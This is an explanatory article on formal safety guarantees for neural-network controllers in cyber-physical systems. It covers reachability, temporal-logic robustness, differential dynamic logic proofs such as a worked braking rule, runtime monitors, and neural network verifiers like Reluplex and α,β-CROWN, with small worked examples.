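# Formal guarantees for cyber-physical systems controlled by AI

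## What a formal guarantee about an AI-controlled machine is

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software senses a physical process and acts on it in a continuous loop. Examples include cars with adaptive cruise control, aircraft on autopilot, power grids and automatic insulin pumps. A formal guarantee about such a machine is a mathematical argument, about a model of the machine, that its behaviour will meet a stated requirement, such as keeping a car at a safe distance from the car ahead or keeping a patient's blood sugar out of the dangerous range. The requirement, written in mathematics or logic, is called the specification.

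Arguments like this used to concern control software that engineers had written by hand or derived from control theory. Increasingly, the controller is a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers set by training. Nobody wrote down the rule the network follows, so it can't be checked by reading. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) list autonomous vehicles, robotic manipulation and power-system regulation among the areas where such controllers have spread, and argue that testing alone cannot give enough assurance for these uses.

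### Plant, controller and loop

Engineers usually model such a machine in parts, as Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan describe in *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*. The plant is the physical part, described by equations of motion. The controller is the software that chooses the next action. A model of the environment covers everything else, such as wind, a driver's habits, or what a patient eats. Outside influences on the machine are called disturbances, and the model either limits their size or gives them probabilities. In adaptive cruise control, the plant is the car's own motion, the controller chooses an acceleration, and the environment includes the car ahead, which may brake at any moment. The plant and controller form a closed loop when each one's output feeds the other. Engineers study the controller in open loop when they analyze it alone.

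The plant moves continuously, following an equation of the form ẋ = f(x, u). Here x is the state, the list of numbers (positions, speeds, angles) needed to predict what happens next; u is the control action; and ẋ is the rate at which the state changes. The controller measures x and computes u at the start of each period, then holds u fixed until the next period begins. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) and *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) both assume this scheme, called a zero-order hold. In the 2026 edition of a yearly competition for verification tools, described in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), the period ranges from 0.02 seconds for one double pendulum to one second for a docking spacecraft.

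During the hold the machine acts on an old measurement, so a careful proof has to cover the motion between samples as well as the samples. A model that mixes continuous motion with discrete steps or switches in this way is a hybrid system. Researchers often simplify it to a discrete-time model, x⁺ = f(x, u), where x⁺ is the state one period later, but the proof then covers only the sampling instants. One of the four tools in the 2026 competition, immrax, supports only continuous feedback, so its team analysed every benchmark without the hold. Strictly, those results apply to a slightly different machine from the one the benchmark describes.

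Engineers sometimes use a neural network to replace a good controller that is slow or awkward to run. Model predictive control, for instance, searches at every step for the best sequence of future actions, and a network can learn to imitate its answers. The competition's controller for a simple car model was trained by imitation. When there is no controller to imitate, reinforcement learning can train the network by trial and error against a numerical reward. Kresse and colleagues consider this especially appealing where the desired behaviour is hard to program directly but easy to score. The docking spacecraft's controller was trained with reinforcement learning. Neither method gives a guarantee, because imitation fits the network to finitely many examples, and a controller that earns a high reward can still crash on rare occasions.

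### The form of a guarantee

Verification results for these machines are conditional statements, and the conditions matter as much as the conclusion. *If* the plant obeys the model, *if* the start lies in a given set X₀, and *if* the disturbances stay within given bounds W, *then* the specification φ holds. In symbols:

for every x(0) ∈ X₀ and every disturbance w ∈ W, the resulting run satisfies φ.

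Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan define verification similarly. Statistical methods weaken the guarantee from "every run" to a stated probability, but it still depends on conditions.

The competition's cruise-control benchmark shows how specific the conditions get. The network has five layers of 20 neurons and commands the car's acceleration every 0.1 seconds. The car ahead starts at a position between 90 and 110 and the controlled car between 10 and 11, with speeds in narrow ranges around 32 and 30, respectively. The car ahead then suddenly slows, with an acceleration command of exactly −2. The specification requires the gap D_rel to stay at or above a safe distance, D_safe = 10 + 1.4·v, for the next 5 seconds, where v is the controlled car's speed. A proof covers infinitely many starting positions, but not a lead car that brakes harder than the −2 command.

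The size of X₀ matters just as much. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, verified a controller that balances a pole on a cart, but only after its team had shrunk the starting range to 40% of its original width in each of four dimensions, leaving about 2.6% of the original volume (0.4⁴). No proof about the model can establish the first condition, that the machine behaves as its model does.

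Specifications come in a few common types. A safety property requires the machine never to enter an unsafe state. A reach-avoid property also requires it to reach a destination. In one benchmark, a robot must keep clear of a square obstacle for 6 seconds and be inside a goal region at the end. Stability concerns a resting point, such as the upright position of a pendulum. This point is asymptotically stable if runs that start near it stay near it and eventually settle there.

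Guarantees also differ in how much time they cover. A bounded-time guarantee covers a fixed span, like the 5 seconds above, but not what happens afterward. An unbounded guarantee covers all future time, which a passenger would presumably want, and usually requires a different kind of argument.

### Signal temporal logic and robustness

Requirements about time need a precise language, and the usual choice is signal temporal logic. Its formulas compare measured quantities with thresholds and combine the comparisons with "and", "not" and operators such as "always" and "eventually", each of which can carry a time interval. The cruise-control requirement becomes

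□[0,5] (D_rel − D_safe ≥ 0),

where the box means "always": at every moment from 0 to 5 seconds, the gap is at least the safe distance.

A run either satisfies this formula or violates it, but an engineer would also like to know how narrowly. Fainekos and Pappas proposed reading temporal formulas as distances for this reason, and Donzé, Ferrère and Maler (2013), in *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL*, gave an algorithm that computes the resulting value in time proportional to the length of the recorded run. The value is the run's robustness, ρ. For a simple comparison y ≥ 0, the robustness is y itself. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, "always" takes the smallest value over the interval and "eventually" the largest. For cruise control, then,

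ρ = the minimum of D_rel(t) − D_safe(t) over 0 ≤ t ≤ 5.

In the least favourable start that the benchmark allows, the gap is 79 and the speed is 30.2, so the safe distance is 52.28 and the margin at time zero is 26.72. The robustness of that run is at most 26.72, because "always" takes the smallest value over the run, and it is lower if the margin shrinks while the car ahead slows.

A run satisfies the formula if ρ is positive and violates it if ρ is negative. Zero is inconclusive, as *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) points out, because a value exactly on the threshold scores zero whether the formula allows or forbids that value. Donzé and colleagues also prove that if a run has robustness ρ > 0, every other run whose signals stay less than ρ away from it at all times satisfies the formula too. Runs outside that distance may violate the formula, and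 a guarantee has to cover all the runs from X₀.

### Verdicts, and what they are worth

A verification tool can return verified, falsified or unknown. A method is sound if every property it verifies is true of the model. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns verified or falsified. Most closed-loop methods for neural networks are sound but not complete, partly because no algorithm can decide exactly which states a sufficiently general hybrid system will reach.

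The tools instead compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every possible behaviour and perhaps some impossible ones. If this set includes no unsafe states, the machine cannot reach one, and the proof is complete. If it does include unsafe states, the result shows very little, because the machine may be unable to reach any of them. As Kresse and colleagues stress, failing to certify a controller does not mean that the controller is unsafe. For example, CORA returned "unknown" for the docking spacecraft. The simulated runs looked stable, but the computed sets grew explosively over the 40 seconds.

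Falsification is the directed search for a counterexample, which is a starting state and a run from it that violates the specification. An ordinary simulation contains numerical error, so it may show a violation that the model itself would not produce. When CORA's random simulations find a violation, the tool therefore recomputes that run with rigorous enclosures before it reports a failure. Sasaki and colleagues record that CORA showed in this way that the competition's airplane controller violates its specification.

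The central idea in guarantees over unbounded time is the invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. If an invariant contains every allowed starting state and no unsafe state, the machine is safe forever. Kresse and colleagues look for an invariant while computing the system's possible states forward in time. If all the states computed for step k+1 lie inside the set for step k, and no motion so far has touched the unsafe region, then further steps add no new states and the guarantee holds for all time.

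The invariant must exclude states that look harmless but make later harm unavoidable. For example, a car close to an obstacle has not hit anything yet, but at high speed it cannot brake in time. Much of the effort goes into finding the boundary between such states and those the invariant can include.

### Why testing cannot cover the state space

A single simulation takes little computing, and people do find failures this way. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) survey methods that search simulations for disturbances that make a system violate its specification. But a search that finds no failures does not prove there are none. The competition's quadrotor has twelve state variables, and six of them vary over the starting set. Trying every combination of 100 values for each of those six would take 100⁶, or a trillion, runs. At a millisecond per run, that is about 32 years of computing, and the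 starting states between the grid points would remain untested.

An engineer might feel comfortable judging how a smooth, well-understood controller behaves between tested inputs, but this is unwise with a neural network. *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran and Xiang, 2020) notes that networks can react incorrectly to even slight changes in their inputs. It also describes a way to extend results from finitely many simulations to infinitely many inputs, by dividing the inputs into small cells and bounding how far the output can move within each. If the bounds are sound, the simulations become part of a proof; otherwise, they are evidence only about the inputs tested.

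### A small example

A toy system makes these definitions concrete. Its state is a single number x, perhaps the distance of a cart from the middle of a track, and each step of the plant simply adds the control action:

x⁺ = x + u.

The controller is the network

u = −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x).

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and applies ReLU to the sum. The network has two of these neurons, with input weights 1 and −1 and constants of zero, and it combines their outputs with weights −0.5 and 0.5. The cart may start anywhere with |x| ≤ 1, and it is unsafe if |x| exceeds 1.

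From x = 0.8, the first neuron gives 0.8 and the second gives 0, so u = −0.4 and the cart moves to 0.4. From x = −0.6, only the second neuron is active, so u = 0.3 and the cart moves to −0.3. On either side of zero, the formula reduces to u = −0.5x, which makes the closed loop x⁺ = 0.5x. Each step halves the cart's distance from the middle, so the interval [−1, 1] is an invariant, the cart is safe for unbounded time, and x = 0 is asymptotically stable.

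Under the specification "always 1 − |x| ≥ 0", the run 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, … has a robustness of 0.2, its smallest margin, which occurs at the first moment. A run that starts at exactly x = 1 is also safe, but its robustness is zero, which is the inconclusive case.

After one step, the exact set of reachable states is [−0.5, 0.5]. The interval [−0.6, 0.6] over-approximates this set and is tight enough to prove that the step is safe. The interval [−1.5, 1.5] is also an over-approximation, so a method that returned it would be sound. But it overlaps the unsafe region, so the verdict would be "unknown" even though the system is simple enough to check by hand.

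The guarantee depends on assumptions about the disturbance and the plant. Suppose a disturbance w pushes the cart at each step, so that x⁺ = x + u + w. As long as |w| ≤ 0.5, the new position is at most 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 from the middle, and the proof still holds. With w = 0.6, a cart at x = 1 moves to 1.1, which is a counterexample. If the motor is instead wired backwards, the real plant is x⁺ = x − u. The same network then drives the cart outward, x⁺ = 1.5x, and a cart that starts at 0.8 is unsafe after one step. In all these cases, any property proved about the network in open loop, such as |u| ≤ 0.5 whenever |x| ≤ 1, remains true.

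### Kinds of evidence

Researchers back claims about such machines with several kinds of evidence, which differ in what they claim and in what they take for granted.

| Kind of evidence | What it claims | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Logical proof | Every run of the model meets the specification, often for unbounded time | The model, and the correctness of the proof checker |
| Exhaustive computation | No run from the given starts violates the specification, usually up to a fixed time | The model, the starting set and the disturbance bounds |
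| Certificate | A function whose inequalities hold throughout a region shows that runs stay safe or settle | The model, and a sound check of the inequalities |
| Statistical bound | The specification holds with at least a stated probability | Samples that represent the conditions of use |
| Runtime enforcement | A checked component keeps the machine safe whatever the network outputs | The model behind that component, its sensors and its fallback action |
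| Trials on real machines | The machine met the specification in the trials | The resemblance of later use to the trials |

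## Proofs in a logic of programs and differential equations

A proof that a car never hits an obstacle has to cover the car's software and its motion together. Differential dynamic logic, or dL, handles both in one language, whereas ordinary program logics deal only with software and calculus only with motion. André Platzer, a computer scientist at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, published dL in 2008, and he and his collaborators have since used it to prove control rules for trains and aircraft safe for unbounded time. People wrote those rules and could read them, but extending such a proof to a trained network takes extra work, and a general method for doing so appeared only in 2024.

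### Hybrid programs

A hybrid program describes a machine in a small programming language. Most of its statements resemble ordinary code, but one kind lets time pass while the variables follow a differential equation. In the table, x′ means the same as ẋ, the rate at which x changes.

| Statement | Effect |
|---|---|
| x := e | Set x to the value of e |
| x := * | Set x to any value |
| ?Q | Continue only if Q is true now |
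| x′ = f(x) & Q | Let x follow the equation for any length of time, as long as Q stays true |
| α; β | Run α, then β |
| α ∪ β | Run either α or β |
| α* | Repeat α any number of times, possibly zero |

Several of these statements allow a choice, which represents whatever the controller or the environment might do. The formula [α]ψ is true in a state if ψ holds after every run of α from that state, while ⟨α⟩ψ is true if ψ holds after at least one run, as *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) explains. Since a differential equation may stop at any moment, "every run" includes runs that end partway through a control period, so a proof of [α]ψ also covers the motion between samples.

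The safety claim for a controlled machine then has the form

φ → [(ctrl; plant)*] ψ.

If the start satisfies φ, then ψ holds however many times the controller and the plant take turns.

A proof of such a formula breaks the program into simpler programs, step by step, until only arithmetic about real numbers remains. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (Hellwig, Schäfer et al., 2025) gives two typical rules: [α; β]ψ is equivalent to [α][β]ψ, and [α ∪ β]ψ is equivalent to [α]ψ and [β]ψ together. The quantifier elimination algorithm can decide any such arithmetic statement built from polynomials, but its running time grows so fast that it cannot handle large formulas in practice.

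Loops need an invariant, because nobody can check infinitely many repetitions one at a time. To prove φ → [α*]ψ, it is enough to find a formula J with three properties:

- φ → J: the invariant holds at the start.
- J → [α]J: one round of the loop preserves it.
- J → ψ: it implies safety.

This is ordinary mathematical induction. Finding J usually takes most of the thought.

Differential equations have a similar rule. Some have simple solutions that can be substituted into the formula, but many do not, and a differential invariant avoids the need for one. To prove that e ≥ 0 stays true during the motion, one shows that it is true at the start and that its rate of change e′ is never negative where the motion is allowed. Computing e′ takes only the chain rule and the right-hand side of the equation. For example, the equations x′ = y, y′ = −x move a point around a circle, and their solution involves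 sines and cosines. To prove that the point's distance from the centre never changes, one only needs to calculate that the rate of change of x² + y² is 2xy − 2yx = 0.

The theorem prover KeYmaera X carries out these proofs. A user or an automatic script proposes steps, and the prover's core accepts only valid ones. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) proves that a model of a controller from Autoware, an open-source driving system, is safe by showing that both the control step and the motion preserve a loop invariant with several parts. Once the problem was split into cases, the automatic check for differential invariants handled most parts, but two needed further algebra by hand. An older proof also had to be redone from scratch because it relied on scripts that newer versions of the prover no longer offer.

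### Deriving a braking rule

Suppose a car drives at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance d. It can brake with deceleration B or speed up with acceleration A, and its controller makes a new decision at least every T seconds. One round of the loop is

((?G; a := A) ∪ a := −B); t := 0; {d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T and v ≥ 0}.

The condition v ≥ 0 means that braking cannot push the car backwards. The safety requirement is d ≥ 0. The remaining unknown is G, the condition under which the car may accelerate.

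A car that brakes from speed v needs a distance of v²/(2B) to stop, which suggests the invariant

J: v²/(2B) ≤ d.

Since v²/(2B) is never negative, J implies d ≥ 0. The proof that braking also preserves J uses a differential invariant. While the car brakes, the spare distance d − v²/(2B) changes at the rate −v + v = 0, so it stays constant until the car stops.

Accelerating uses up spare distance. After T seconds the car has covered vT + AT²/2 and its speed is v + AT. It must still be able to stop from there, so

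vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ d.

Multiplying out the square and collecting terms gives

G: v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + Tv) ≤ d.

The distance needed grows throughout the period, so if the condition holds after T seconds, it also holds at every earlier moment.

With v = 20 m/s, B = 6 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, the stopping distance is 400/12 = 33.33 m. The second term adds (4/3)(0.01 + 2) = 2.68 m, so the car may accelerate only if the obstacle is at least 36.01 m away. Between 33.33 m and 36.01 m, the car must brake immediately to avoid a collision. Closer than 33.33 m, no controller can prevent one. With a slower controller (T = 1 s), the same car needs 61.33 m before it may accelerate.

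The resulting rule is a control envelope, which specifies the safe actions in each state and leaves the choice among them to the controller, which might optimize for comfort or fuel use. Because A, B and T are symbols in the proof, the result applies to every car with positive values of all three. But the proof assumes that the car can always brake at B. If a wet road cuts the real deceleration to 4 m/s², stopping from 20 m/s takes 50 m, and a car that follows the 36.01 m rule can crash.

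### ModelPlex: checking one decision

The envelope is a program with open choices, while a real controller produces one number at a time. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and Platzer, connects the two. Write a⁺ for the acceleration that the controller has just chosen. ModelPlex starts from a formula of the form ⟨ctrl⟩(a = a⁺), which is true if some run of the envelope ends with that choice. It then applies the rules of the logic until no program is left. For the car, the result is

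a⁺ = −B, or (a⁺ = A and v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + Tv) ≤ d).

Evaluating this monitor formula takes only a few multiplications. At 20 m/s, it accepts both actions when the obstacle is 40 m away, but only braking at 35 m.

The derivation is a proof, so nobody has to trust a programmer to translate the envelope into a check correctly. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) describes ModelPlex as automatic and recalls its central theorem, that the resulting formula preserves the safety of the proved model. ModelPlex can also produce a formula that compares the measured motion with the plant model. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) presents this as a way to deal with differences between the model and the machine.

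Engineers can run these formulas as monitors while the machine operates, and can also use them beforehand to check every decision a network could make.

### VerSAILLE: carrying the proof over to a network

In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) call their version of this idea VerSAILLE.

1. Take an envelope with a finished proof of φ → [(ctrl; plant)*]ψ and its loop invariant J.
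2. Use ModelPlex to derive the monitor formula M(x, u), which is true if the envelope allows action u in state x.
3. Ask a network verifier, a tool that checks a network's outputs over whole regions of inputs, whether any state x satisfies J while the network's action g(x) violates M.
4. If no such state exists, conclude that φ → [(α_g; plant)*]ψ holds, where α_g is a hybrid program that behaves exactly like the network.

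The question in step 3 concerns only the network and contains no differential equation, loop or time limit. Its answer still settles what happens in the closed loop, again by induction. The machine starts in J. The network's first action satisfies M, so it is one of the actions the envelope allows, and the original proof shows that the machine is still in J at the next decision. The same argument applies to every later decision.

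The cart from the small example fits this scheme, with the invariant |x| ≤ 1 and |x + u| ≤ 1 as a suitable monitor formula. The network outputs u = −0.5x, so |x + u| = 0.5|x|. This is at most 0.5 when the invariant holds, so step 3 finds no violation.

The main worked example from Teuber and his co-authors is cruise control behind a car driving at constant speed. The invariant is again a stopping-distance condition, now with the gap and the relative speed. They trained two networks by reinforcement learning and checked them with their tool, N3V, for gaps from 0 to 100 and relative speeds from −200 to 200. N3V found that the larger network, which has four layers of 64 ReLU neurons, produced unsafe actions for about 3% of inputs, some of which caused crashes in simulation.

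The team used the tool's list of all unsafe regions to repair the network. They retrained it twice, starting about 13% of its practice runs in those regions. The new network passed in all cases except when a gap below 0.08 coincided with a narrow range of relative speeds, in which case an emergency brake could take over. This guarantee has no time limit, unlike the 5-second requirement in the competition's cruise-control benchmark. However, VerSAILLE lets users restrict the proof to the range of values on which they trained the network, and the guarantee no longer covers a run that leaves that range.

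The team also tried four tools that compute the closed loop's possible states directly, giving them only 0.009% of the states that N3V had verified. One tool took 711 seconds to prove safety over a period of 0.1 seconds, and the other three returned no verdict. N3V took 124 seconds to prove safety for its whole region over unlimited time. The comparison favours N3V somewhat, because N3V starts from an envelope that someone has already proved safe, while the other tools start from the equations of motion.

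### Mosaic: polynomial conditions

Step 3 is difficult in practice because most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, such as 2x + y ≤ 3, while stopping distances involve v². The formulas also mix "and" and "or" freely, but the verifiers require one region of inputs and a list of forbidden outputs. Teuber and colleagues built a second method, Mosaic, to handle both problems for networks made of linear pieces, including ReLU networks.

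Mosaic first adds straight-line bounds above and below each curved condition. It then drops the curved conditions, leaving a linear problem that includes every real violation and perhaps some false ones. It divides the input space into regions that don't overlap and combines all the forbidden outputs for each region into a single query, so the verifier never has to explore the same inputs twice.

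Mosaic then checks whether each violation reported by the verifier is a false alarm. Each violation lies in a region where every ReLU neuron stays either on or off, so the whole network reduces there to a linear formula plus a constant. Mosaic substitutes this formula into the original polynomial conditions and gives the result to a general-purpose solver. The solver handles only as many unknowns as the network has inputs (two for cruise control), however many neurons the network has. If the exact conditions have no solution in that region, the alarm was false. Teuber and colleagues prove that the procedure is sound and complete.

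The division into regions matters most for formulas with many alternatives. For one property of an aircraft collision-avoidance network, naive rewriting could produce up to 39 trillion logically possible cases, which nobody ran, while Mosaic produced about 19,000 queries. For cruise control the difference is much smaller, at 2,400 cases against 20 queries. Even so, none of the six general-purpose solvers tested on the entire cruise-control problem, network included, solved it. Three ran past a 12-hour limit, one ran out of memory and two stopped without an answer. N3V finished in about two minutes or less.

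However, the largest network the team had verified by 2024 had only 270 ReLUs. Some verifiers can handle hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, but they check only tiny neighbourhoods of particular inputs, while VerSAILLE has to cover all the inputs inside the invariant. In the worst case, the computation required still grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

### Few networks pass

Teuber and colleagues say the bottleneck for further case studies is instead the small number of networks that are safe for unbounded time. Their own experiments support this, because the larger cruise-control network failed before retraining and most of the aircraft cases failed.

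The team trained a network to steer a simulated zeppelin around obstacles in gusty wind. After 1.4 million training steps, the network flew an evaluation of 30,000 time steps without a crash. The team expected to verify that it was safe or nearly so, but instead found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The training had drawn gusts uniformly at random, which almost never produces the sequences that cause trouble.

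A machine whose network fails the check may still be safe, because it may never reach the state in question or the envelope may be stricter than safety requires. Under the braking rule above, a car that accelerates when it is 35 m from an obstacle and moving at 20 m/s breaks the rule, but it might never get that close at that speed. A designer with a failed check can therefore retrain the network, look for a more permissive envelope, or prove that the network keeps the machine out of the states where the check failed. Once the envelope allows every action that leaves some way to stay safe, loosening it further would allow unsafe actions.

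### Finding the envelope automatically

VerSAILLE also needs someone to supply the envelope. A page of algebra is enough to derive one for braking in a straight line, but many systems have no such simple rule. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) automates part of the search for an envelope. An engineer writes the hybrid program, including the possible actions and the equations of motion, and leaves blanks for the invariant and the condition on each action, which the algorithm fills in.

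The algorithm treats control as a game between the controller and an environment that tries to cause a safety violation. The best possible invariant is the set of all states from which the controller can prevent a violation forever. A formula for that set exists, but the algorithm can't evaluate it directly because it contains a loop. The algorithm therefore makes the game harder for the controller, for instance by making it commit to a single action. Any state from which the controller wins the harder game is also safe in the original.

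In their train example, the single action is braking, which gives the same stopping-distance invariant as for the car. The algorithm then derives the condition for one period of acceleration to end inside that invariant, which is G with "less than" in place of "at most". Other problems need more than one action. For example, a power station that must produce energy before dispensing it needs two switches between actions. The algorithm therefore tries strategies with one switch, then two, and so on.

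On eight benchmarks, this took between 14 and 49 seconds, and KeYmaera X confirmed every result. Six of the envelopes were as permissive as possible. For the other two, a parachutist and a robot moving along curves, the equations have no convenient solution, and the algorithm found safe envelopes but no proof that they were the most permissive. All eight models are small, and the computation required for quantifier elimination limits how well the method scales to larger ones.

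Safety alone can also be a poor goal, since a train that never moves is safe. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to goals such as reaching a destination. Each decision point gets a formula describing the states from which the controller can still achieve its goal, and the envelope allows any action that leads to another such state. In a loop, the controller may repeat an action any number of times, as long as it always has a way to finish.

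For systems with more variables, Hellwig and colleagues use fast numerical software to compute a candidate envelope. The software rounds numbers, and nobody has proved its code correct, so they check its output with KeYmaera X. KeYmaera X must prove that every allowed action keeps the machine safe throughout one control period, and that another allowed action exists when the period ends. Much of the proof consists of showing that one many-sided shape lies inside another. Quantifier elimination is too slow for this, so the numerical software also outputs a witness, a short list of numbers that makes the containment easy to confirm.

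*Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (2026) uses the same division of labour for bounded-time claims. An untrusted program turns the results of a reachability computation into a proof that KeYmaera X can check. The test problems include a system with seven variables over 20 units of time. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) prompts a language model to propose a simple control strategy and state all its assumptions, and a later step turns the reply into formal constraints. A bad proposal wastes time, but it cannot get a false claim accepted if a sound prover checks the final result.

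### Joining the two halves of the proof

VerSAILLE leaves one more gap. KeYmaera X checks the proof about the envelope and N3V checks the network, but no program checks that the two results fit together. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), including Samuel Teuber, point out in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* that this last step relies on a pen-and-paper argument. The results could fail to match if, for example, the two tools used different versions of the same condition.

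In the language Vehicle, an engineer writes the condition on the network once, and Vehicle translates it for both the network verifier and a general-purpose theorem prover. The demonstration uses a car in a crosswind, which must never leave the road if the wind shifts by at most 1 per unit of time and the position sensor is never off by more than 0.25. The proof requires the network's output to stay within 1.25 of x₁ − 2x₀ whenever the current sensor reading x₀ and the previous reading x₁ are both at most 3.25 in absolute value. Under the wind and sensor limits, any network that satisfies this condition keeps the car on the road forever. The condition is linear, so an ordinary network verifier can check it without Mosaic.

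Daggitt and colleagues completed this proof in four theorem provers, using a simplified model that moves in discrete steps. In one of them, Rocq, they also proved that a medical device with a neural controller stays safe for unbounded time, using a model with continuous motion. They believe this is the first such result in a general-purpose prover. The theorem prover checks the argument about the device, but the claim about the network still comes from a separate network verifier.

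## Checking the neural network on its own

VerSAILLE and Vehicle both leave one question to a network verifier: does the network's output meet a condition for every input in some region? The region B is usually a box, with a range for each input. Li and colleagues, whose tutorial explains the verifier α,β-CROWN, write the question as

F(x) > 0 for every x in B,

where F is any quantity computed from the network. To check that the first output always exceeds the second, for example, one adds a layer that subtracts them and asks whether the difference stays positive.

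Image classifiers fit the same form. For them, B is the set of images that differ from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel, and F is the gap between the score of the right label and that of the highest-scoring wrong label. For a controller, B is more often a large part of the state space.

### Exact methods

Mosaic and exact verifiers both rely on the fact that a ReLU network reduces to a linear formula once its on/off pattern is fixed. Linear programming, a fast standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, can then check the network for that pattern. But a network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, about 10⁹⁰, so an exact method has to rule out most of them without checking each one.

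Guy Katz and colleagues managed this in *Reluplex* (2017) by extending the simplex algorithm, the classic method of linear programming. Their solver looks for a counterexample, meaning an input in B, with matching values for all the neurons, that breaks the condition. Each neuron gets one variable for its value before ReLU and another for its value after. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that these values may temporarily violate the ReLU function during the search. For example, if a neuron has −2 before and 1 after, the solver can change the 1 to 0 or the −2 to 1, and then has to restore any linear equation that the change broke. To make sure that it finishes, the solver may need to split the problem into one case with the neuron on and another with it off, but often this isn't necessary.

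A candidate that satisfies every constraint is a counterexample. If every case ends in a contradiction, the condition holds throughout B. In tests on aircraft collision-avoidance networks, Reluplex could handle networks about ten times as large as earlier methods could. Its successor Marabou, released in 2019, accepts more types of network, computes tighter bounds on the neurons' values and can divide the work among several processors.

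Another exact approach uses a mixed-integer solver, a program for linear problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let z be a neuron's input, which lies between L < 0 and U > 0, and let y be its output. With a variable d that can only be 0 or 1, four inequalities describe the neuron exactly:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ U·d, y ≤ z − L·(1 − d).

Setting d = 1 forces y = z, and d = 0 forces y = 0. A neuron whose input never changes sign needs no d, so some tools first run a bounding method that takes little compute to find as many of these neurons as possible.

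Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete. A claimed counterexample is quick to check, but nobody knows an algorithm that avoids exponential running time in the worst case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The problem is hard because ReLU networks can encode logic puzzles. The inputs a, b and c can stand for statements, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "a or b or not c" fails only when a and b are 0 and c is 1. The neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. More neurons can force the inputs to be 0 or 1, because a − ReLU(2a − 1) is zero at those values and positive in between. All these quantities can be zero at once exactly when all the clauses can be true together, and deciding whether they can is the textbook example of an NP-complete problem.

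So every known exact method will take unreasonably long on some networks. The theorem is about the worst case, however, and can't be used to predict how long a particular network will take to check.

### Linear bound propagation

Bounding the output takes less computation than finding its exact range. The crudest method propagates intervals through the network layer by layer. Take the cart from the small example, with x in [−1, 1] and u = −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x). Both neurons' outputs lie in [0, 1], so u lies in [−0.5, 0.5], which happens to be exact. But the next position, x + u, then gets the range [−1.5, 1.5], which overlaps the unsafe region, because the calculation does not account for u being negative whenever x is positive.

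Linear bound propagation keeps this connection by using straight lines as bounds. If a neuron's input z lies between L < 0 and U > 0, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ U(z − L)/(U − L),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph. If the input never changes sign, ReLU is already a straight line over the whole range and needs no approximation.

For the cart, L = −1 and U = 1. With α = 0.5, the lines are

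0.5x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5,

−0.5x ≤ ReLU(−x) ≤ −0.5x + 0.5.

The network subtracts half of the first neuron and adds half of the second. An upper bound on u therefore uses the lower line for the first neuron and the upper line for the second, and a lower bound does the reverse:

−0.5x − 0.25 ≤ u ≤ −0.5x + 0.25.

Adding x shows that the next position lies between 0.5x − 0.25 and 0.5x + 0.25, so the cart is at most 0.75 from the middle after the step. This proves that the step is safe, which was not possible with the intervals.

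Repeating the calculation with a general α gives a maximum distance of 1 − 0.5α. This is 1 at α = 0, which is only just good enough, and falls to the exact value of 0.5 at α = 1. In larger networks nobody can pick the best slopes by hand, so α,β-CROWN adjusts them by gradient ascent, the same kind of search that trains networks.

For a network with many layers, Li and colleagues describe a calculation that starts at the output and works backwards. At each ReLU layer, it replaces every neuron with one of its two lines, depending on the sign of that neuron's coefficient. At each linear layer, it substitutes the weights. At the input, this produces a bound of the form F(x) ≥ a·x + b. The bound is easy to minimize over a box, because each input takes the lower end of its range if its coefficient is positive and the upper end if it is negative. The limits L and U for each hidden neuron come from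 running the same procedure on the layers before it.

One backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. The method also works for sines, products and other functions that have straight-line bounds, so F can contain the plant's equations as well as the network.

### Branch and bound

If the bound's minimum is positive, the condition holds. Otherwise, the verifier can split the region and repeat the check on each piece. Splitting the cart's range at zero makes the bounds exact. On [0, 1], the first neuron is always on and the second is always off, so both bounds become u = −0.5x. On [−1, 0], the second neuron is on and the first is off, and both bounds are again u = −0.5x.

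α,β-CROWN usually begins with a gradient-based search for a counterexample. If that fails, it bounds F once over the whole region, and it starts splitting only if the bound is too loose. A graphics processor (GPU) can bound tens of thousands of pieces at the same time. The verifier can split the input with the widest range, but it often does better to split the one whose range, multiplied by the size of its coefficient in the bound, is largest.

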